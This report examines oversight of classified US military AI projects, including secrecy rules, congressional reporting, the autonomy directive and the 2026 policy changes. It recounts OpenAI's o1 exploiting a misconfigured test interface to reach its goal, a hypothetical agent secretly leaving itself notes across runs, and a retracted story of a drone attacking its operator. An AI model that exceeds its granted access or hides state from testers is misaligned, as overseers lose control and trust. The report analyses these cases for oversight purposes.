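# Oversight of classified military AI projects and what happens when staff cannot control the system

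## What a classified AI project is and what losing control of one means

A classified AI project is government work on artificial intelligence that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may lawfully learn about. The government may classify the project's existence, its purpose or only its results. A clearance is a government's formal decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. The United States has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A person has a need to know when whoever holds the information judges that the person requires it for an official task. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore does not entitle an engineer to read the test results of another Top Secret project. Some projects, including US special access programs, set stricter requirements for both clearance and need to know.

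Classification applies to information, so a project can be publicly known while details of its use are secret. Officials of the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, speak openly about Maven, a system begun in 2017 that picks out objects in imagery and video for analysts, but much of the information it handles is secret. A classification label is also an unreliable guide to how sensitive material is, since a report on a failed test, for example, may be classified out of habit. In an August 2026 notice to industry, described by ExecutiveGov, the Air Force acknowledged that hundreds of officials have the authority to make initial classification decisions, and that their outdated tools contribute to high error rates and frequent overclassification.

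*Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published for Congress on October 14, 2026, gives the department's definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns, making predictions or taking action. This definition covers both a program that spots trucks in satellite photographs and a frontier AI model, which is a general-purpose model among the most capable at the time. Private companies build most frontier models, and which models qualify changes within months. Many now work as agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of actions instead of only answering questions.

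Emergent behavior is behavior that arises from training, scale or interaction and that a system's builders neither specified nor predicted. Artificial life is software, robots or engineered organisms that researchers build to show properties of living things, such as reproduction and evolution. Researchers often run artificial life experiments to see behavior they did not predict.

### Four kinds of failure

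Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system cannot reliably predict, correct or stop what it does. People often use the phrase for milder events, which need different remedies.

The most ordinary of these events is a malfunction, in which the system does its assigned job badly or not at all. In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated among American forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals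 intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as an official report, and sent it out. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

The consequences could have been terrible, but nobody had lost control of the chatbot, which took no action of its own. The failure was that it answered a question wrongly and nobody checked the answer before the planes took off.

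Unpredicted behavior can also be harmless. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, with occasional random errors, inside a simulated computer called Tierra. Programs of about 45 instructions that Ray had not written soon appeared. These parasites lacked any copying code and reproduced by running their neighbors' code. They did no damage because they could run only inside the simulation, which Ray could switch off at any time. A single surprise like this is not loss of control, but it becomes a warning if surprises continue and the staff can no longer predict what the system will do next.

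A system exceeds its authorized scope when it takes actions, or reaches data and machines, that nobody gave it permission to use. An early, small example comes from OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model. In a hacking exercise, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the target failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a misconfigured interface for managing the exercise's software, and used it to launch a fresh copy of the target with a command that printed the string. The testers had not meant to leave this route open, though they could still end the run at any moment. In a classified setting, the equivalent might be an agent that has permission to search one program's files and finds a way into another's.

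The most serious case is a system that its staff cannot stop. The clearest historical example, which did not involve AI, is a self-copying program that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released onto the early internet in November 1988. It spread much faster than he had expected because he had set the rate at which it reinfected machines too high. Although Morris understood the program and wanted to stop it, he had no working means of doing so. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the program had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help.

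Staff can also lose control of a system while its controls still work. Military Times reported that at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems can recognize a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She noted that AI has cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers. An operator who approves every recommendation for lack of time has the authority to correct the system but not the ability. Whether that counts as loss of control is partly a matter of degree, but it is probably more common than a machine that resists shutdown.

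The four failures also differ in how people would discover them. Staff can catch a malfunction by comparing the output with the facts. A breach of scope may leave no visible flaw in the output, so that only a record of the system's actions reveals it. Staff may not discover that they can't stop a system until they try.

### The scale of current work

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that directs the whole department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. It sets up seven lead projects. Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal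 is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. Project Grant concerns deterrence, and Enterprise Agents concerns office work. GenAI.mil has the widest reach, giving three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models at all classification levels.

Hegseth also gave each military department, combatant command and defense agency 30 days to pick at least three more projects to follow those seven, and he ordered the acceleration of "special initiatives" that appear only in classified annexes. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what the people responsible for it intend, so Hegseth was accepting a higher chance of unintended behavior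 in exchange for speed.

Officials of the department's central AI office told GAO that it had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story on the audit, gives the number as more than 300 projects. A use case is a specific scenario for using AI, so a single model can account for several, and the total doesn't measure how many classified projects exist. GAO took the figure from the department's own count. The ten projects whose officials GAO surveyed give a better idea of what the work involves. They include tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

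The intelligence agencies also have AI projects. The CIA alone had more than 300 in 2025, according to its deputy director, Michael Ellis, cited in ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put a large language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network. In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to bring frontier AI to the Department of Defense's classified networks, as Edwards reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026).

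Supervision has not grown as fast. The October audit found several shortfalls, including that the division that promotes responsible use of AI across the department had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, had already written in a September 21 letter that agencies were putting adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) quotes the letter.

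### What the public record can show

As of late October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that the staff of a classified AI project lost control of their system. The best-known such story was false. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a London conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone attacked its own operator for withholding permission to strike. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

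How much the lack of confirmed cases should reassure anyone depends on the probability, p, that a loss of control would have become public by now if one had happened. Seeing no public case multiplies the odds that one has happened by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were, which is strong reassurance. If p is 0.1, they fall by only a tenth, which should hardly change a reader's mind. Nobody outside the classified world knows p, and it surely varies from project to project.

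There are good reasons to think it is low. When The Daily Beast asked about the Chinese ship for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a department official replied that as a matter of policy the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. Officials who follow that policy give the same answer whether a story is true or invented, so the reply is not evidence either way. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said at the Lantos hearing that facts about military AI have often come from investigative reporters and whistleblowers rather than government disclosures.

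The department's annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties need not specify whether AI contributed to an incident, according to Military Times. The same article describes the missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, which killed at least 168 people according to UN and Iranian officials. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the department whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. US investigators have said that American forces probably carried out the strike, but the department had not released their findings when the article appeared, and the public cannot tell whether AI played any part.

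The ship incident is mixed evidence about p. Four people talked, and the story came out within about half a year, so a serious error can leak. But this one had spread across several commands and put aircraft in the air, so a great many people knew of it. A failure inside a laboratory with thirty cleared staff would have far fewer witnesses. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before. If so, some of those probably never reached the press.

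None of this is evidence that a hidden case exists, since there would be the same silence if no such case had ever occurred. Much military AI is also too narrow to escape its operators' control. Software that labels objects in a video feed, for example, cannot copy itself or block a shutdown. Agents with access to networks and tools may be able to, but they arrived on classified systems so recently that even a complete record with no incidents would cover only a short time.

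Even the staff of a classified AI project may not know whether they have lost control of the system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and a scholar of military ethics, told the Lantos hearing that with more complex AI systems it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards how the system reached a particular recommendation. An official may therefore truthfully report no loss of control only because nobody had the means to detect one.

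It is therefore more useful to examine whether a secret project could notice a loss of control and act on it. That depends on six safeguards. Rules set out what the system may do and who is responsible for it. Tests look for behavior outside those rules before the system is put into use, and records show what it does afterwards. Staff who see something wrong need a lawful way to report it, and reviewers from outside the project need enough access to judge whether the staff are right. Somebody must also have the authority and the technical means to halt the system. These safeguards depend on one another. Testers need rules to test against, auditors have little to audit without records, and an official with the power to halt a project will not use it on a problem they never hear about.

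## How secrecy limits who can see a problem

All six safeguards depend on people, and secrecy rules determine who may examine a project. In the United States, a project can pass through several stages of restriction, each of which excludes some people who might have noticed the system misbehaving.

### How a project becomes secret

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules for classification, and the Department of Defense's 2024 policy for secret programs still rests on it. An official with original classification authority, meaning written permission to make the initial decision that information is secret, must find that three conditions hold. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must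 also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If the official has significant doubt about the need to classify the information, it must remain unclassified.

Many secret documents never go through that judgment. Anyone who copies, summarizes or quotes classified material applies its markings to the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it requires no special authority. If an engineer writes a memo about odd behavior and quotes a Secret test log, those passages are Secret too, even if nobody has considered whether disclosing the behavior would harm the country.

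Readers of those passages must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The readership can still be wide, because one agency may usually pass the memo to another without asking the agency that wrote it, and agency heads must make classified information as accessible as possible to people who qualify.

Special access status excludes most of those readers. Only a few officials, including the Secretary of Defense and his deputy, may create a special access program (SAP) unless the president authorizes someone else. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access "reasonably small".

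The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), a binding department-wide instruction, describes how a project is considered for special access program (SAP) protection. After the department's SAP central office opens a file, the sponsoring office has 45 days to submit a plan explaining in plain language what needs protecting, why ordinary controls are insufficient and when the protection should end. The project then joins an existing SAP, becomes a new one or is refused special protection. Special protection lapses after 210 days without a decision unless someone grants a waiver. The plan does not have to cover who will still be able to test or review the system once fewer people have access.

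Officials acknowledge that some SAPs exist but keep the details secret. They conceal the existence of unacknowledged SAPs from anyone not authorized to know about them. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged SAP that the Secretary has also exempted from normal reporting to Congress.

Contractors on a SAP may also escape ordinary security inspection. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency normally inspects companies that hold classified contracts, but the Secretary or his deputy can "carve out" a SAP from its supervision. The instruction makes this the general rule. By July 2029, every part of the department that uses the agency to inspect SAP contractors must appoint another security office. The replacements must meet the same minimum standards, but the organizations that manage the SAPs will choose them. The agency's inspectors check how a company protects secrets, so they were never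 likely to discover that a model was behaving strangely, but without their visits a worried employee has one fewer outsider to talk to.

### What Congress is entitled to know

A federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 119, sets out what Congress must be told about special access programs (SAPs). It requires a report to the defense committees by March 1 each year, giving the total budget request for SAPs and each program's brief description, main milestones and costs. A second report, due by February 1, lists new SAPs and justifies their status. The Secretary of Defense must also report before changing a program's classification or making its classified information public, normally at least 14 days ahead. No SAP may start until 30 days after the committees receive notice of it.

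According to an editors' note in the Code, the duty to submit the two annual reports ended on December 31, 2021, under a law passed in 2016. Some reporting probably continues, because under the department's 2024 instruction officials must still contribute to SAP reports to Congress "as required". The note does not affect the 30-day wait.

The Secretary may waive the requirement to include information in any of these reports, case by case, if he determines that including it would harm national security. He must then give the information and his reasons to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. The statute defines the defense committees as six bodies, which are each chamber's Armed Services Committee, Appropriations Committee and Appropriations defense subcommittee. That makes at most 12 people. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number at eight, which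 fits two leaders from each of the four full committees.

The waiver's wording covers the reports but not the notice or the 30-day wait, so the full committees should hear of even a waived program before it starts. Some other secret programs can start sooner. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, or 10 U.S.C. 119a, covers programs that have extra access controls but are not SAPs. The Secretary may start such a program before the 30 days end if waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage, and notify the committees within 10 days. A parallel law on nuclear security in the U.S. Code (2020) lets the responsible administrator waive the wait altogether.

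Since December 2021, Section 119a has also barred the Secretary from limiting the defense committees' access to any classified program within their jurisdiction, including special access programs. That ban is hard to reconcile with the department's instruction, which denies ordinary committee members access to waived programs.

The reports required by section 119 cover money, milestones and status, so the Secretary could comply in full without mentioning a test in which a model behaved unexpectedly. The section's waiting period applies to starting a SAP, but the instruction allows officials to place a new capability under an existing SAP. On a plain reading, a team could add an AI agent to a ten-year-old program without triggering a new notice.

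### One anomaly in three settings

Suppose an engineer is testing an AI agent that sorts maintenance records. In three of 200 runs, the agent saves a note in a shared folder, and it follows that note in later runs. Nobody designed it to do this. The behavior may be harmless, but it could let the agent carry instructions from one run to the next without the testers' knowledge.

A researcher in an open university laboratory who finds a problem in an AI system can post the logs online the same day. Someone elsewhere who has seen the same problem in another system can reply, and others can try to reproduce it.

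A staff member on a Secret project that isn't a special access program can't tell the public about a problem, but she can show the system's logs to any cleared person who needs them for official work, with no fixed limit on how many people that is. Several million Americans hold clearances, though only a few would need the logs. They might include testers at another agency, a government laboratory using the same model, or the staff of an inspector general, the official who audits an agency from within.

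A staff member in a waived special access program (SAP) cannot freely choose whom to ask about a problem. An outside expert can get access only if someone in the program nominates them and an approving official agrees. In Congress, the instruction limits access to five people on each defense or intelligence committee, and only for programs within that committee's jurisdiction. They are the chair, the ranking member, the majority and minority staff directors, and one security manager. That makes 20 people across the four defense committees, or 30 if all six bodies named in the statute are counted. If the program also counts as intelligence work, the two intelligence committees raise the maximum to 40.

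| Outside the project | Open laboratory | Secret project | Waived SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and press | Anyone | Nobody | Nobody |
| Engineers elsewhere | Anyone | Those with a clearance and a need to know | Those nominated from inside and then approved |
| Members of Congress | Anyone | Those who need it for their work | 8 to 16, unless the Secretary or his deputy adds more |
| Congressional staff | Anyone | Those with a clearance and a need to know | 12 to 24, unless the Secretary or his deputy adds more |
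| Government Accountability Office auditors | Anyone | Those with a clearance and a need to know | Those whom officials admit for a specific project |

The executive branch also has reviewers with access to SAPs, including a small group whose posts give them access to every SAP in the department, but the instruction doesn't give their number. The 20 to 40 people in Congress are those whom someone could lawfully tell about the notes. Not all of them would necessarily hear about the notes, and few are likely to know how an AI agent should behave.

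### Why colleagues cannot compare notes

Secrecy also limits what people inside classified programs can share with each other. The department arranges its SAPs in tiers, with broad "umbrellas" at the top, then compartments, then sub-compartments. A person with access to one tier normally has access to everything beneath it, but not to parallel compartments. Two engineers could work in the same building on the same underlying model and be forbidden to tell each other how it behaved.

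For some SAPs, the officials who grant access may consider whether a newcomer would help separate but related programs work together. For the more restricted SAPs, which the department calls Strategic Enabler SAPs, the instruction forbids them to consider this. If an engineer asked for access to a neighboring compartment because its staff might have seen the same fault, officials could not take that reason into account.

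Secrecy can make a problem much harder to notice even when every team is competent. Suppose ten compartments use the agent from the example, and each sees the strange notes at random, about once every two months. Suppose a team investigates only after three sightings in one month, because one or two look like a glitch. The chance that any of the ten teams investigates in a given month is about 13 percent. If the teams pooled their logs, they would see five cases in an average month, and at least three in about 88 percent of months. Pooling would also produce more false alarms, but staff could compare the cases to check for a common cause.

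The department has partial remedies. It groups similar secrets into a single SAP, and its central office can give selected people access to many programs. Someone with that access can see across programs, but is more likely to be a senior manager than the engineer reading the logs, and would have to know that there was something to compare.

Access restrictions can outlast a project. When the department archives a special access program (SAP), its protections stay in place and only the offices that administer SAPs keep access, though they may admit others to inform current work. A team starting on a similar system five years later may never learn that an earlier one failed, unless an administrator notices the connection.

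### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that secrecy and AI make each other's problems worse. In an essay for Just Security and a 2025 book, she calls the combination a "double black box". The first box is national security decision-making. Extensive classification hides it, Congress has too few staff and too little expertise to examine it closely, and courts largely defer to the executive. The second is the AI system, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation. Overseers who do manage to examine a decision therefore find that the officials who made it cannot fully explain it.

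Deeks argues that these officials have the same biases as everyone else, and that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink because fewer outsiders challenge them. She does not assume that they are incompetent or act in bad faith.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, says the book's main contribution is its detailed account of how oversight breaks down. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that an intelligence report came from an AI tool, or why an AI-powered weapon failed, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel accepts this diagnosis, though she notes that others had made the general point before. Most of her doubts concern Deeks's remedies, including whether members of Congress and their staffs could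 evaluate technical information about these systems if they received it. If they couldn't, removing the secrecy would help them less than outside engineers.

For some failures, secrecy and opacity together do no more harm than they would separately. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials caught the chatbot's error by examining its report more closely, without needing to understand the model. A commercial model on a classified network also has many users outside that network, and the flaws they find in public are useful to the classified users too.

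The argument is much stronger for behavior that appears only in the classified setting, with its own data, tools and instructions. When engineers cannot explain a system from its inner workings, they learn about it by having many people try it and compare results, which partly makes up for the missing explanation. Secrecy prevents this in classified projects, so staff who cannot explain their system have few people to ask.

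Deeks's claim about sloppiness is harder to test. She appeals to history in general and does not compare error rates in secret and open programs. Anyone making that comparison would need the secret records.

### The case for secrecy

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) states that special access programs exist to keep adversaries from learning about the most sensitive systems, technologies and operations. AI strengthens this reason for secrecy in at least one way, because a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can be copied. A rival who stole them could strip out the model's safeguards, search it for weaknesses and run it without paying to develop it.

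Publicizing a failure can also be dangerous. If a targeting program mistakes trucks with a certain painted pattern for buses, an enemy who learns this can paint the pattern on its own trucks. Some test results are therefore unsafe to release, even when the public has a clear interest in safety.

Classified programs can still be run with discipline. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors on submarines since the 1950s under tight classification and, by its own account, has never had a reactor accident. It relied on exacting training and a central office with authority over the reactors from design to disposal. The department's SAP rules also require internal supervision. An oversight authority must make sure that each program stays within its approved scope, and the department's operational test director places selected SAPs that are buying new systems under independent test oversight.

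The Navy's record with nuclear reactors shows that a secret organization can be careful, but its methods do not carry over easily to AI. Reactor physics was well understood, and crews ran similar reactors for decades. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models leaves little time to build up that kind of experience.

Existing rules also allow a middle course. The Obama administration's order tells officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, and to put a small amount of secret material in a separate annex where practicable. Officials could restrict access to a model's weights and its targets while telling a wider group of cleared engineers that the agent leaves notes for itself. When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head or a designee may show classified information to someone without a clearance, but one of them has to hear about the problem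 first.

### Secrets that should not be secret

The argument for secrecy is weakest where officials classify more than they need to. The Air Force conceded in its August notice that they often do, and on October 5 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of a technical remedy. Lawrence (2026) describes his memorandum in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. In it, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap vital data in "stovepipes", or closed channels. Within six months, the department is to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force built.

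If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. Under the executive order, only officials with delegated authority may make those decisions, so the tools can lawfully guide or record a decision, but a person must make it. The department had not said which AI models it would use. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabeling but could also misclassify information faster than people do. An AI tool may therefore come to influence who can read about the failures of other AI systems.

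Neither the notice nor the memorandum, as reported, includes the share of decisions that are wrong. Both serve to justify new software, which is a reason to stress the problem. Still, it would be unusual for a department to exaggerate its own errors by much.

Officials have sometimes classified information for reasons unrelated to national security. On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had just taken over the atomic bomb program, sent a memo to its office in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He told staff to withhold and classify as Secret any document that referred to experiments with humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb program and later the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, in most cases without telling them what it was.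 Few people outside the government knew any of the patients' identities until 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome named several of them in The Albuquerque Tribune. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that officials had kept information about human experiments secret partly because they feared embarrassment and legal liability.

Haywood's instruction would be unlawful under the Obama administration's order, which forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The order also encourages anyone with authorized access to challenge a classification they believe is wrong, protects them from retribution and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. But SAPs are designed to give few people access, so few can bring a challenge. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification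 across the government, can also inspect SAPs, but for the most sensitive ones an agency head may restrict access to the office's director alone.

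## Which rules bind a military AI project

The few people who can see inside a secret project need rules to judge it by, and American rules on military AI vary widely in how binding they are. A statute binds the Secretary of Defense unless Congress has given him the power to waive it. A presidential memorandum binds the agencies it addresses until a president withdraws it. The Department of Defense's directives and instructions bind its staff, but its leaders can rewrite them. Strategies and memos set out what those leaders want but often leave open who must do it. Most of the rules about keeping control of military AI are directives or memos, so the department could loosen them without a vote in Congress.

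### The autonomy directive

The most detailed of these rules is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to every part of the department and makes no exception for classified programs. It does not bind the CIA, which is a separate agency.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes systems that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks but not all tanks of a certain model. A missile that steers itself to a tank its crew has chosen is semi-autonomous, while a drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank it recognizes is autonomous.

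The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". That phrase never appears in the department's policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research group.

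An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding, which means making it available for real operations. The following weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against very fast or very numerous attacks, and that target only equipment, such as incoming missiles;
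- supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a microwave beam that stops an engine.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, must approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI staff and military planners supports them.

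Before development, these officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intends, and must end the engagement or request input from an operator if it cannot. Its sponsors also need a preliminary legal review, a plan for testing and a plan for applying the department's ethical principles.

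Before fielding, the officials can no longer rely on plans alone and must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that operators have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. Tests must have shown that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior they discover later.

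The reprogramming requirement deals most directly with loss of control, because it provides for unexpected behavior that testing misses. It is harder to meet with AI than with ordinary software, which a programmer can often fix by changing a few lines. Correcting a trained model usually means retraining it, which can change its behavior in other situations.

The Department of Defense defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, so the officials need not insist on the lowest possible risk. The department does not set a numerical limit for acceptable levels.

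An approval does not cover a later version if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials reviewed. A team that retrains its model every month has to judge each time whether the difference is that large. The directive gives no threshold, and the working group advises on the question only when asked.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. On a plain reading, though, a waiver does not remove the separate duty to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which includes analyzing "unanticipated emergent behavior".

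Critics and supporters disagree about how much the 2023 revision changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it kept several loopholes from 2012, including the waiver. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, considered it equally valid to say that the revision tightened the requirements by adding the ethical principles and that it made autonomous weapons easier to develop by clarifying the path to approval.

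There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The exemptions may have covered everything, developers may have avoided designs that would need approval, or few projects may have got far enough to need it. A Breaking Defense article on the 2023 revision supports the last explanation, since it describes even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs as still experimental. The 2019 statement is too old to show how often officials use the review today.

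### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore did not apply to the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, and it would not apply to the agent in the earlier example that sorts maintenance records and leaves notes for itself.

The directive's cyber exclusion probably matters most for loss of control, because a hacking agent can copy itself to other machines, while a drone with a faulty model eventually runs out of fuel. The Morris worm showed how quickly even a simple program can spread beyond its author's control. Other rules, many of them secret, govern who may approve cyber operations, but the directive's checks on reprogramming, monitoring and deactivation do not apply to hacking agents.

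Software that links sensors to weapons is harder to classify. An AI system might find targets, rank them and assign each one to a missile battery, with an officer approving every strike. Each missile would count as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, even though the software did most of the selecting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would make senior review more likely for projects like Agent Network. It could also overload the reviewers, because the software changes constantly and each large change might need fresh approval.

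An article in Just Security recommends tighter definitions instead of an overhaul. It argues that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons with the newer idea of "agentic warfare", and that this can lead to dangerous oversights when forces use these weapons. Tighter definitions would reduce the confusion, but they would not by themselves extend the directive to cyber agents or office software, which it excludes by subject rather than through vague wording.

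### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the autonomy directive, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before.

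The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive as of early December. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. Congress may know more, because the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. In a passage that DefenseScoop (2026) quotes, he warned that a revision that greatly weakened the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

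His concern is about what the department might do, since the memorandum does not order it to drop any particular safeguard. The 2012 directive stood for a decade while the technology changed, so annual reviews could even help by providing a chance to add rules for agents. But weapons take years to build, and auditors will find it harder to hold a project to a standard that may change several times before the project is finished.

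### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Before June 2026, a broader set of rules covered much of the AI that the autonomy directive leaves out. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security. The framework banned some uses. For "high-impact" uses, it required safeguards such as realistic testing, review by people independent of the project and continued monitoring.

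Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that Trump's memorandum rescinded and replaced Biden's. The rescission also covers "associated guidance", without naming the framework. As a companion document, the framework is the most obvious example of such guidance, so it has almost certainly lost its force too.

The framework barred agencies from circulating an intelligence report based solely on AI output without warning its readers. The analyst who used a chatbot to produce the report on the Chinese ship seems to have done roughly what this rule banned, shortly before Trump withdrew the framework. If so, the mistake happened even though a rule against it was in force.

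In the replacement, the White House requires national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. This standard covers chatbots and cyber tools as well as weapons, so it is broader than the autonomy directive, but it contains none of the directive's specific checks.

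The memorandum left the details to later documents. Officials had 90 days to issue a policy, with a classified annex, on governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing. Agencies need to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate". Outsiders may therefore never see all of the rules that replace the earlier framework, which was fully public.

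The public text also has a gap in how it covers failures. It defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance, data loss or data spillage. That definition would not clearly cover an agent that does its job well but uses machines without permission. None of the orders in the public text use the term, though the classified annex might.

EPIC, a Washington privacy group, accuses the memorandum of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That judgment is premature on the question of control, because a strict governance policy could restore much of what the framework required, while a weak one would leave "controllable" with little practical meaning.

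### The ethical principles and the tenets

The department's ethical principles for AI have survived these changes, at least on paper. The Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles on February 21, 2020. AI must be responsible, meaning that people exercise judgment and remain accountable. It must be equitable, with deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, and traceable, so that the relevant staff understand how developers built it and how it works. It must also be governable and reliable, with reliability requiring well-defined uses and testing throughout its life.

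The last principle directly concerns loss of control. It requires staff to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It does not specify how quickly staff must be able to stop a system, who may order a shutdown, or how often staff must rehearse one. A project could therefore claim to be governable without ever having tried to stop its system.

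The autonomy directive makes the principles a requirement for AI in weapons. Their basis for the department's other AI is still the Secretary's original memo.

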